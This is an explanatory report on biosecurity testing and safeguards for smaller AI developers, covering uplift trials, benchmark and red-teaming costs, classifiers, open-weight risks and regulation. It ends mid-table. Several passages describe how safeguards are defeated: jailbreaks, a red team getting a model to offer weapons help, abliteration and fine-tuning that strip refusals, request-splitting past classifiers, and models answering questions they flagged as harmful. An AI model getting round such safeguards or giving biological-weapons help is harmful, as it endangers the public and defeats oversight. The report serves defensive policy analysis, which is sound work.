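# Public biosecurity testing and safeguards for smaller AI developers

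## Biological misuse duties and the argument that they shut out small developers

Biological misuse of AI is the use of a model to help make, obtain, enhance or release a harmful biological agent. Governments and the larger AI companies now expect anyone who builds a highly capable model to test it for this danger and to add protections if the results are worrying. This expectation developed around a few companies with large staffs and close government contacts. It increasingly applies to smaller developers too, meaning companies, university groups and nonprofits that train or adapt models without those resources. Critics argue that it shields the large companies from competition. One answer is public provision, in which a government, nonprofit or industry body supplies tests, guidance, protections and threat information free or below cost.

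### How a model could help, and why the size of the help is disputed

Most of the facts that a would-be attacker needs are already on the internet. Language models mainly make this information faster to find and easier to apply to a particular case. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes models that gather scattered information, tailor it to the user's situation, explain procedures and find the fault in a failed experiment. Some can also operate specialised biological design software for users who could not run it themselves. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more a person can do with a model than without it, usually compared with internet search alone.

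In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists in a test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols. That same year, several large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, released models with extra protections because their tests could not rule out that the models would give a novice meaningful help. This is a weaker finding than having observed such help.

Two trials published in February 2026 support different conclusions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), biology novices worked on hard problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to language models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert comparison. However, the study had only 57 participants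 and involved no laboratory work.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without language models for eight weeks, on laboratory tasks that model the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with models finished the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without. So few finished that the estimate is imprecise. The ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without could be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62, so models might hinder novices or more than double their success. The group with models did get further, leading at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

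A common explanation for the gap between on-screen and lab results is tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes only from practice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this explanation for one task using chat transcripts and lab notebooks. The original coding credited 56 people in the model group with requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which suggested that poor manual skill was the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, which raises the success rate to 41%. Much of the failure therefore came from earlier choices of materials and method, on which the models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The 41% is an upper bound, since the people who chose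 wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest path to misuse needs only foundational lab skills. However, MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that quite a few scientists consider existing measures sufficient. Sceptics can also point to barriers that advice alone does not remove, such as the need to buy equipment and obtain regulated materials.

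Weapons treaties and national security law prevent researchers from testing uplift directly, so they substitute harmless procedures and debate how well the results carry over. There is good evidence of uplift in planning and troubleshooting, but uplift across a whole laboratory workflow remains unproven. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so it is a poor guide to what current models would do.

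### Four kinds of evaluation

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or of how well its safeguards work. Developers use four main kinds to assess the risk of biological misuse.

Knowledge questions are the cheapest tests to run. The tester gives the model a fixed set of questions and a program marks the answers. In one common format, the model must pick out every true statement from a list of four to ten. NIST, the US standards agency, has drafted advice on running such tests and invited comments on it until March 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to ExecutiveGov's summary of the draft, automated tests suit structured, verifiable and stable tasks, and work less well when a person is part of what the tester wants to measure.

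Tests also become less useful once their questions circulate, because developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident. Held-out tests avoid this by keeping the questions from developers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes one from the neighbouring field of chemistry, a set of 600 questions that the company Scale AI built with CAISSI, the US government's AI testing centre at NIST. The roughly 30 models in the first round averaged about 50% accuracy. In most cases where they identified a question as potentially harmful, they answered it anyway, so the test provided information about both their abilities and their safeguards.

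Agent tasks give the model tools and a multi-step job, such as writing and running code to solve a design problem, and the tester scores the result. They are closer to real work than a quiz but take more engineering to build and run.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try any approach they can think of to get harmful help from a model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the security company Mindgard spent a week on Kimi 2.6, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and got it to offer help with weapons, including biological ones. This kind of exercise shows that a safeguard can fail, but it takes a biologist to judge whether the resulting text would actually work.

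Human uplift trials measure uplift directly by comparing people who have access to a model with people who do not. They are slow, need many participants, and produce results that soon go out of date. The method is also still being developed. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) discusses the methodological problems of such trials, and in November 2026 NIST opened a first public draft of official guidance for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SI stands for "super intelligence").

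A developer cannot reliably predict the result of a trial from a model's quiz score. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices working with them, so the novices were not getting the models' best help. A high quiz score can therefore overstate what a user will achieve. It can also understate it, because a real user may talk to several models for hours and correct mistakes along the way.

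### Safeguards, and why open-weight models keep few of them

A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that large AI developers founded and fund, covers the main types and their weaknesses in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025).

Data filtering removes hazardous documents from the training data so that the model never learns them. Vaccine research draws on much of the same virology, so heavy filtering also makes the model less useful to legitimate users, and the model may still infer the missing information from harmless material. Refusal training comes later and teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. It leaves the underlying knowledge in place, so a cleverly worded prompt (a jailbreak) can sometimes get round it.

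A safety classifier, or guard model, is a separate model that reads requests or answers and flags those that break a policy. Two measures of its quality are recall (the share of harmful requests it flags) and the false-refusal rate (the share of legitimate requests it blocks). A patient user may get past it by splitting a harmful project into requests that each look innocent. Developers therefore also monitor accounts over time for suspicious patterns and control access, for example by checking users' identities or releasing a model first to a small vetted group.

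Most of these safeguards depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download, run and modify. Whoever downloads it can leave out the classifier, and the developer cannot monitor accounts or turn users away. Refusal training is built into the weights, but a modest amount of further training can undo it, as can "abliteration", a technique that removes a model's tendency to refuse. The model-sharing site Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", according to CBS News. Data filtering is harder to undo because the model has less knowledge to unlock, and researchers are working on tamper-resistant safeguards, which are meant to survive changes to the weights. Safeguards are rarer still in specialised biological models. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey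 of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any.

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models, arguing that openness helps defenders and lets outsiders find and fix flaws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open weights were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. A smaller developer that publishes its weights cannot rely on the protections a large company applies on its own servers, even if it gets them for free.

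### Where the duty to test comes from

Companies made safety commitments before most of the relevant laws were passed. At the 2024 Seoul summit, leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each agreeing to publish a framework stating which capabilities would trigger extra safeguards. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. The frameworks from Frontier Model Forum members list general measures such as refusal training and monitoring, but do not specify which of them suit biological risks.

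Legislators have since turned parts of this practice into duties:

- The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them and reduce the risks they find. It presumes such risk above 10^25 training operations, a measure of the computing used. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply and includes biological weapons among the risks to assess.
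- California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, including help with biological weapons.
- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, places similar duties on large developers.
- Illinois SB 315 likewise concentrates on the largest companies.

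Most smaller developers therefore fall outside these laws today. Even Evo 2, which Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* describes as the largest biological AI model at the time of writing, took only 2.25 × 10^24 operations to train. That is less than a quarter of the European threshold and about 2% of the Californian one. Hopkins nonetheless argues that the government should evaluate a very small number of biological models alongside the frontier systems, because their training data may give them more worrying biological abilities than their size suggests.

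Even where no statute applies, a small team can be expected to address biological misuse, because customers, funders or hosting platforms may ask for the kind of evidence that large companies publish. A firm that hopes to grow also has to plan for the legal thresholds. The European threshold is based on computing, so a company with few employees and a lot of hardware can cross it.

### The moat argument and public provision

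A moat, in business language, is whatever keeps competitors away from an established company. The moat argument holds that safety duties work as one, and it rests on three premises:

1. Testing and safeguards carry a fixed cost, which depends on the danger under examination and hardly at all on the developer's size.
2. A fixed cost weighs more on a small firm than on a large one.
3. The established companies helped to write the duties.

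A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue than of a large one's. If, for illustration, compliance costs $1 million, that is 10% of revenue for a firm earning $10 million and 0.01% for a firm earning $10 billion. The actual cost is an empirical question, but it also depends partly on policy choices, since a narrower duty would cost less to meet. Hopkins observes that frontier companies run large numbers of complex biosecurity evaluations, and advises the government's testing centre to concentrate on pandemic-level risks instead of copying them.

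The claim that large AI companies wrote the rules is true in a looser sense than critics sometimes suggest. SB 53 requires a document much like those the leading companies were already publishing, and Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. Model providers also took part in the consultations on the European code, though independent experts drafted it. This influence doesn't prove that the companies intended to exclude anyone, and the July letter on open weights shows that large companies do not all want the same rules. The argument doesn't depend on intent, however, because high fixed costs would hurt newcomers whoever wrote the rules. The companies' involvement is still a reason to doubt that anyone taking part was looking for a cheaper design.

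Legislators can exempt small developers, as most of the laws above do, but an exemption does nothing about the danger that a small developer's model may still pose. The alternative is public provision, which keeps the tests and is meant to lower F for the developers who can least afford it. Hopkins proposes a version for biology, in which the government centre would select the few biological models that merit attention and offer their developers help with evaluation. Funding has begun in Britain, where, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, a new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the companies pay in full, two thirds of that money will come from firms that, according to the moat argument, benefit from the duties.

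### Public goods, club goods and tester time

What a public provider can give away, and to how many people, depends on two properties economists use to classify goods. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if the supplier can stop people from using it. A public good is neither. A published manual is an example, since anyone can read it without permission and without leaving less for other readers. A club good, such as a subscription database, is excludable but not rival. A private good, such as an hour of a consultant's time, is both.

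| Service | Does use leave less for others? | Must the supplier keep some users out? | Type of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published guidance | No | No | Public |
| Downloadable safety classifier | No, though running it takes computing | No | Public |
| Hazardous test set | No, until it leaks | Yes | Club |
| Sensitive threat information | No | Yes | Club |
| Testers' time, laboratory trials | Yes | Yes, once demand exceeds supply | Private, with public funding |

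Public goods are easy for a funder to justify, because each extra user costs almost nothing. Markets are also worst at providing them, because every developer gains if someone else pays for the manual and so has a reason to wait.

Hazardous test sets are harder to share. The questions themselves may instruct an attacker, and they stop being a reliable measure once developers have seen them, so the supplier must use gated access, releasing them only to applicants it has checked. Checking takes time and tends to favour organisations the supplier already knows. If only those organisations get access, the scheme could recreate the barrier to small developers that it was meant to remove.

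Testers' time is a different problem, because a biologist who spends a week red-teaming one model cannot spend that week on another. Making the testing free to developers does not increase the time available, so the provider needs a rule for who goes first. That rule matters most to smaller developers, who are the least able to buy the same help elsewhere.

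## What testing and safeguards cost a small developer

The moat argument depends on how large the fixed cost is. Published prices cover only a few of the costs of testing and safeguarding one model release, so the rest have to be estimated. The estimates below assume that a staff member costs $200,000 a year including overheads (about $4,000 a week), an outside biologist charges $100 an hour, and a high-end AI chip rents for $3 an hour. A university group would probably pay less for staff, and a company in San Francisco more.

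### Tests that need no laboratory

Running existing benchmarks is cheap because others have already paid for the questions. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) provides free software that tests a model on nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and hacking, plus 283 open-ended requests about biological weapons that a model should refuse. Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, has published 500 of the 1,010 expert-written prompts in its FORTRESS benchmark, each with a marking scheme that a program can apply. A day on a server with eight high-end chips would cost about $600, and a week of an engineer's time for setup would bring the total to roughly $5,000.

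Private questions cost much more, since specialists have to write and check them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting test on which o3 outperformed most experts, cost $0.4 million. Its figure for LAB-Bench, a broader set of biology research questions, is $2.9 million. A small developer could manage with a narrower test. At five expert hours per question, 100 questions would cost $50,000, and the developer could reuse them on its next model. The questions may soon become too easy, though, as METR notes that new models seem to beat most benchmarks within months.

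The cost of red-teaming depends almost entirely on how many hours the developer buys. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack an Anthropic model protected by an early set of safety classifiers. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of dangerous questions, and estimated that the testers spent more than 3,000 hours. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports over 1,700 hours of red-teaming on a later system. At $100 an hour, that testing would cost more than $170,000.

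Few small developers could pay for that, and a cheaper exercise finds less. Testers of an older Anthropic system found four jailbreaks that worked on every target question, after 27 hours on average. On an improved system, they found one, after 100 hours. These times count only the testers who succeeded, so a developer learns little if it hires one biologist for a week who finds no problems. A budget of 100 hours, or $10,000, is a reasonable minimum.

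Developers of open-weight models need a further test, because users can remove the models' refusals. In an adversarial fine-tuning test, the developer removes the refusals itself before release, then measures what the altered model can do. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* automates a basic version of this test for models of up to about 300 billion parameters on a single eight-chip server. Computing is a minor expense, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) puts the cost of removing safety training at a few hundred dollars. Including two weeks of staff time, the basic test costs about $10,000.

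A thorough test estimates how dangerous the model could become if someone trained it further to cause harm. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how OpenAI did this before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, by fine-tuning them to be as capable as possible in biology and other risk areas. METR (2025), one of the outside reviewers, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. A team of ten people is unlikely to design such a test alone if a company with OpenAI's staff needed that much advice. The computing cost of fine-tuning is a further obstacle for anyone who wants to test thousands of models, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

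### The $1.9 million laboratory trial

The laboratory trial of novices by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million, according to METR, one of whose researchers helped run it. LAB-Bench cost more to create, but any developer can now run it for very little. A trial's result covers only the models tested, so trials are the most expensive kind of test for a single release.

Most of the money went on making the trial realistic. Participants could use a fully equipped laboratory at biosafety level 2 (the standard for work with moderately hazardous organisms) for 39 four-hour sessions. They had no protocols and no instruction apart from safety training and a short course on using language models. They had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. Staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The models ran without safety classifiers,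 so the trial measured what they could contribute to a novice's work, but not how well a product with safeguards would have resisted misuse. METR says the project took a team of four more than a year.

The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the actual rates were 6.6% without models and 5.2% with them. With so few successes, the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers later pooled all five tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. That probably rules out a very large effect for mid-2025 models, but a smaller developer could hardly afford to spend $1.9 million on such an imprecise estimate for its own product.

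Sharing a trial makes more sense because, as METR points out, most of the costs are fixed and adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. METR proposes about two trials a year, funded jointly by AI companies or run by government institutes, with benchmarks used between trials. This trial already had several funders, including the Frontier Model Forum and the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio. Those two each had one representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

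But pooling has limits. Participants could switch freely between models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so the result cannot be attributed to any one model. To measure the effect of a small developer's model, the organisers would need a separate group of participants, and Hong and colleagues had calculated that they needed about 75 per group even assuming optimistic success rates. METR also limits its proposal to releases that a developer can partly reverse, which excludes open-weight releases.

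### Classifiers, monitoring and paperwork

The running cost of a good classifier has fallen sharply. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers system used one classifier to check requests and another to check answers. Sharma and colleagues found that the two classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues replaced them with a single classifier that checks each answer together with the request. It was harder to fool but cost about 50% more to run than the version they compared it with.

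They then cut the cost in two stages. First, they had a small classifier screen all traffic and pass only the suspicious part, about 10%, to a larger one. Together with more efficient software and newer models, this made the system 5.4 times cheaper. Next, they replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the main model already produces as it writes. The final system cost 40 times less than the single classifier they had started from, and it flagged 0.05% of real traffic. Applied to the original 23.7%, these factors imply an overhead of roughly 36% for the single classifier, 7% after the first stage and 1% for the final system. These are only estimates, because the measurements come from different models, but the last agrees with Anthropic's figure of about 1%, quoted in *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design.

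A small developer should budget for safeguards to add more than 1% to the cost of running its model. A probe works only on the model it was trained for, so each new model needs its own. A classifier also adds proportionally more to the cost of running a smaller model, because computing per word rises roughly in line with the number of parameters. A classifier with 8 billion parameters adds about 2% to the cost of running a 400-billion-parameter model and about 100% to the cost of running an 8-billion-parameter model.

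Building the classifier is another expense. METR says that recent classifiers for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons probably took teams of software engineers months to build. Three engineers for four months would cost $200,000. A free classifier would remove most of this expense, but the developer would still have to test the installation. For example, Sharma and colleagues traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a fault in the surrounding software, which let users receive up to 128 more tokens (fragments of words) after the classifier had flagged the answer.

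Staff costs depend on how often the classifier flags an exchange. If a service handles 100,000 exchanges a day and a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag, a flag rate of 0.05% means 50 flags and about four hours of work a day, or half a full-time post. A rate of 0.38% means 380 flags and nearly 32 hours, which would take four people. A developer could save money by blocking flagged answers without reviewing them, but it would miss users who keep trying.

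Two weeks of staff time per model ($8,000) would cover a report on the tests, and 40 hours of a lawyer's time at $500 an hour ($20,000) would cover a basic safety framework. The report is useful only if readers can interpret it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent reports with a reporting standard called STREAM and found easy improvements that developers could copy from one another, as well as some aspects of reporting that most of them neglected.

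### The bill for one release

| Item | Cost (estimated unless marked) | What it grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Existing benchmarks | $5,000 | Number of models |
| 100 private questions | $50,000 | Fixed per developer, until the questions leak or become too easy |
| Expert red-teaming, 100 to 1,700 hours | $10,000 to $170,000 | Number of models |
| Basic fine-tuning test (open weights only) | $10,000 | Number of models |
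| Laboratory trial | $1.9 million (published) | Number of trials, which developers can share |
| Building a classifier (hosted models only) | $200,000 | Mostly fixed per developer |
| Running the classifier (hosted models only) | $5,000 to $120,000 a year, if the model's computing costs $500,000 | Use |
| Reviewing flagged exchanges (hosted models only) | $100,000 a year | Use |
| Legal advice and safety framework | $20,000 | Fixed per developer |
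| Report on the tests | $8,000 | Number of models |

Excluding the trial, testing and safeguards cost $100,000 to $260,000 for an open-weight release and $400,000 to $670,000 for the first year of a hosted one. The developer pays about $270,000 of the hosted cost only once, so a second model would cost much less. Running only the existing benchmarks and the basic fine-tuning test would cost about $15,000.

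Testing costs barely change with the size of the company, which supports the first premise of the moat argument. Safeguards fit that premise less well because their running and review costs rise with the number of users. What the duty requires makes the largest difference to cost. Requiring a laboratory trial would multiply a hosted developer's bill by about four to six, and an open-weight developer's by more.

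The table also leaves out delay. Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper* lists disruption to deployment among the burdens of an evaluation, alongside computing and development effort. It describes *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), an article co-written by Irregular's chief executive. The article argues that tests under the EU AI Act should provide meaningful information about risk without an excessive burden. By that standard, it would be hard to justify requiring a laboratory trial of a model that had already done badly on the $5,000 benchmarks.

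### Who tests now

Few developers outside the largest AI companies document any of this work. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review for the research institute RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) examined 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They argued that existing evaluation practice suits closed models, and proposed four practices suited to the particular risks of open weights. One family met all four, and most met none. Because this standard was the reviewers' own, a developer could run ordinary tests and still fail it.

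Sentinel Bio commissioned Epoch AI, a research organisation, to survey specialised biology models. Of 1,196 models released since September 2024, only 2.5% had a documented risk assessment, 2.3% reported a test for dangerous abilities, and 3.2% had any documented safeguard. These figures overstate how common such measures are for biology models, because the survey also included general-purpose language models from the leading companies, which made up 60% of the models with risk assessments. Excluding them leaves about a dozen biology models with a risk assessment, or roughly 1%.

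Some of the other 99% of models had little to assess. Nearly half the models in the survey are for engineering proteins or designing small molecules, which make up most drugs, and many of those tools would be of little use to someone trying to cause an epidemic. Epoch may also have missed some assessments because it used language models to extract most of the data from published papers, and it could not count assessments that developers kept private. A fair target would be well below 100%, but 1% still seems too low.

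### Why so few developers test

If money were the main obstacle to testing, only rich developers would test. The leading American companies fit this pattern, but they have also publicly committed to testing. Wealthy developers of open-weight models are a better comparison because they often have not made that commitment.

Dombrowski and colleagues examined what Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had disclosed by mid-2025. Meta said it had assessed chemical, biological and nuclear risks for its Llama models but published neither methods nor results. Alibaba's report on Qwen-2.5 included a short safety section on topics such as crime, fraud and privacy. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for its R1 model. As far as the researchers could tell, neither Meta nor Alibaba had tested its models with the safeguards removed. Either company could easily afford everything in the table, including the trial,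 and the test they seem to have skipped costs about $10,000 in its basic form. Companies can run this kind of test before releasing open weights, as OpenAI did with a far more demanding version on gpt-oss.

The problem seems to persist. In 2026 the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found it only a few months behind the best closed models on biological and hacking tasks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model refused none of the sensitive tasks that SaferAI set. Z.ai may have run tests that it did not publish. But since a nonprofit could find this out from outside, a company able to train such a model could have too.

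Weak incentives explain these cases better than lack of money does. CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports that public leaderboards rank models on performance within hours of release, while developers test safety in private, to their own standards and with no obligation to publish. A good leaderboard score attracts customers, but a worrying result on a biological test creates extra work and may mean that an open-weight developer has to cancel the release. This gives companies a reason to avoid biological testing when it isn't required.

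Even large firms often have no such duty. In June 2026 an executive order told American agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release. Mark MacCarthy, a technology policy scholar at Georgetown University, writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that the resulting programme apparently excludes open-weight models. He gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, which would escape review because Meta plans to publish its weights. He attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign for it by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new group that speaks for small companies.

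METR says that companies usually have a few days to a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. That is too little time for a trial, and four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was under way. Developers do have time for a benchmark run and a basic fine-tuning test, so a tight schedule is a poor excuse for skipping those.

Expertise is a more serious constraint, especially for a small team. A grant would not help a developer that could not find a virologist to hire or did not know what to ask one. In an article on the trial, METR says that the main barrier to running more trials is a shortage of talent, above all people who can run complex operations, and that cost matters less than people assume. The article's author has an interest in this claim, having helped to set up the trial and used the article to advertise jobs at the organisation that ran it. Still,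 the gpt-oss review supports the same conclusion.

University groups are the hardest case to judge, and Epoch found that they produce the vast majority of biology models. Some of these models took about one day to train on a single chip, which would cost under $100, so even a $5,000 test would cost more than 50 times as much as the training. Money could be an obstacle, but these groups also rarely have safety staff, and many cannot use the standard benchmarks, because a model that designs proteins cannot answer a multiple-choice question about virology. The Arc Institute did assess Evo 2 before release, which shows that a research institute can do the work, though Evo 2 was an unusually large project.

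Epoch's survey records what developers documented, but not their reasons. Dombrowski and colleagues' free toolkit has been available since 2025, yet most of the open-weight families in the RAND review met none of the four practices. This suggests that price may not be the only obstacle, but the evidence is weak because some developers may never have heard of the toolkit and others may have released their models before it existed. A public programme could get better evidence by offering the same test to a group of developers, with a biologist's help for half of them, and comparing how many in each half accept.

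## Writing guidance that a small developer can follow

A team that has never tested a model for biological misuse has to decide which dangers to consider, which tests to run and when to stop. Working this out alone might take six weeks of staff time, or $24,000 at $4,000 a week. A manual that cut this to two weeks would save 100 such teams a total of $1.6 million.

An agreed stopping point for testing matters as much as the method. Without one, a cautious developer can keep buying tests indefinitely, and a careless one can run a single quiz and call its testing complete. Customers and regulators also have no common standard for judging either developer.

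### Guidance as legal protection

Guidance can also reduce legal risk when a law includes a safe harbour, which protects people from some or all liability if they follow a stated procedure. Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 2026, contains one. A company can defend itself by showing that it found a violation through an internal review and substantially complied with NIST's risk profile for generative AI. The Act does not deal specifically with biological misuse, but a legislature could write a similar clause to protect developers who follow a biosecurity guide.

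The EU AI Act offers something weaker, letting providers of models with systemic risk rely, until formal European standards exist, on the code of practice to show that they comply. Regulators can still find that a company signed the code but did not follow it.

Where no statute applies, a developer sued for negligence could cite the fact that it followed published guidance as evidence of reasonable care. If it had ignored the guidance, the plaintiff could use that as evidence against it. Courts give such evidence weight but do not treat it as conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although most tug operators did not supply them.

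### NIST's drafts

The broadest American guidance is NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. NIST's testing centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. It appears never to have published a final version, so anyone using the guidance is relying on a draft from a previous administration.

Under the draft's seven objectives, developers should anticipate how people might misuse the model, plan how to manage the risk, protect the weights from theft, measure the risk, address it before release, respond to misuse after release, and publish suitable information about the process. An appendix in the second draft applies this advice to chemical and biological misuse.

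Several changes between the drafts match commenters' requests. Scholars at Stanford University urged NIST to strengthen its advice on reproducible and third-party evaluations, to write guidance for other companies in the supply chain, and to protect the release of open models unless there was evidence of marginal risk. Marginal risk is the danger that a model adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. The second draft emphasized marginal risk more, covered open models in more detail, and extended its advice beyond the original developer. These were improvements for small companies, because comparing a model with its rivals costs far less than estimating the absolute probability of an attack.

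A later draft, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmarks. According to *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance* (Smith, 2026), it divides the work into choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Evaluators should begin by writing down which ability they want to measure and how they will use the answer. This is free and prevents the common mistake of running whatever test is available and deciding afterwards what it showed.

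SP 2400-801, NIST's November draft on evaluating uplift, is open for comment until 22 February 2027, so its advice may change. A developer with a modest model can still use the draft, although its title refers to "super intelligence". Federal agencies must now use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", and NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) gives it the ordinary statutory definition of AI, which covers far more than superhuman systems.

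Academic researchers have already written detailed advice on uplift trials. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, start from four kinds of validity that social scientists use to judge experiments. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues shows what each one means in practice:

- Internal validity is whether the model caused the difference between the groups. The trial protected it with random assignment and blind judging.
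- Statistical conclusion validity is whether the data can support the stated result. The trial was weak here, because so few people in either group succeeded.
- Construct validity is whether the harmless tasks are a good stand-in for the dangerous ones, which researchers still dispute.
- External validity is whether the result holds for other people, settings and models. A trial of mid-2025 models does poorly on this count by now.

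Kelly and colleagues add a fifth principle, that other researchers should be able to repeat and verify the work. In the version of their paper on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, they turn the five principles into 33 guidelines, each with a rationale, instructions and supporting evidence.

Such guidelines make a trial better without making it much cheaper. A small developer would gain more from reusable materials. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners for *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* and identified standardised task libraries and versioned evaluation infrastructure among the emerging solutions. A task library would spare each team from inventing its own exercises, and versioning would let later readers see which model and software produced a result.

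### The European code and its terms for smaller firms

Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU code agree to a more formal process. They must write scenarios of how harm could occur, evaluate the model and decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable. They then send a report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. In most cases they must also bring in independent evaluators.

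The code allows simpler compliance for small and medium-sized enterprises, which EU law defines as having fewer than 250 staff and limited revenue or assets, and for somewhat larger "small mid-caps". These firms may be exempt from some reporting commitments and can ask the AI Office for support. The relief is mostly administrative. A small signatory still has to find out whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the code does not provide a cheaper biological test for this.

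Few small firms need this relief at present. If a high-end chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, reaching the European threshold would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $21 million at $3 an hour. A firm that can spend this much on computing can probably also afford $260,000 to test an open-weight model, about 1.2% of the computing bill. Firms that adapt someone else's model are mostly outside the rules too, because under the Commission's guidelines they generally count as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original.

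Another provision could save more money, though it favours established companies. A signatory can do less work on a model if it shows that the model is at least as safe as one that has already been fully assessed. Showing this requires detailed knowledge of the earlier model. A large company can use its own previous release, but a newcomer has none and may know little about a competitor's. A public body could correct this by fully assessing a few open-weight models and publishing enough detail for anyone to use them as a reference.

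### The Frontier Model Forum's briefs

The Frontier Model Forum's briefs are shorter than the government texts and cover more biology. In 2025 the Forum published one on thresholds for biological risk and another on types of safeguard. Its *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) covers the newer problem of what happens when a general-purpose model can operate specialised biological software by itself.

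The Forum advises developers to test the combination of model and tools, because each may look harmless alone. Evaluators should check whether the model can choose and run tools, carry out multi-step workflows, reproduce a restricted tool from published papers, and restore abilities that another developer deliberately removed. For higher-risk workflows, the Forum suggests access restrictions, extra authorisation, logging and human review. Safeguards built into the biological tools are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may ignore or disable them.

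The Forum's brief gives a developer a useful list of things to test, but no test questions, pass marks or cost estimates. Some of the advice, such as looking for warning signs across tool calls, code and data access, is of little use to a developer that publishes its model's weights. The Forum calls the brief preliminary and drew on experts from its member companies and outside specialists.

### A 15-person company follows the guidance

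Suppose a company with 15 staff trained a general-purpose model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took 2.7 × 10^24 operations, about a quarter of the European threshold. The company has no legal duty under the EU rules for systemic risk, but a customer has asked for evidence that the model is safe to publish with open weights. The company decides to follow the available guidance.

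| Step | Guidance it can use | Estimated cost | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
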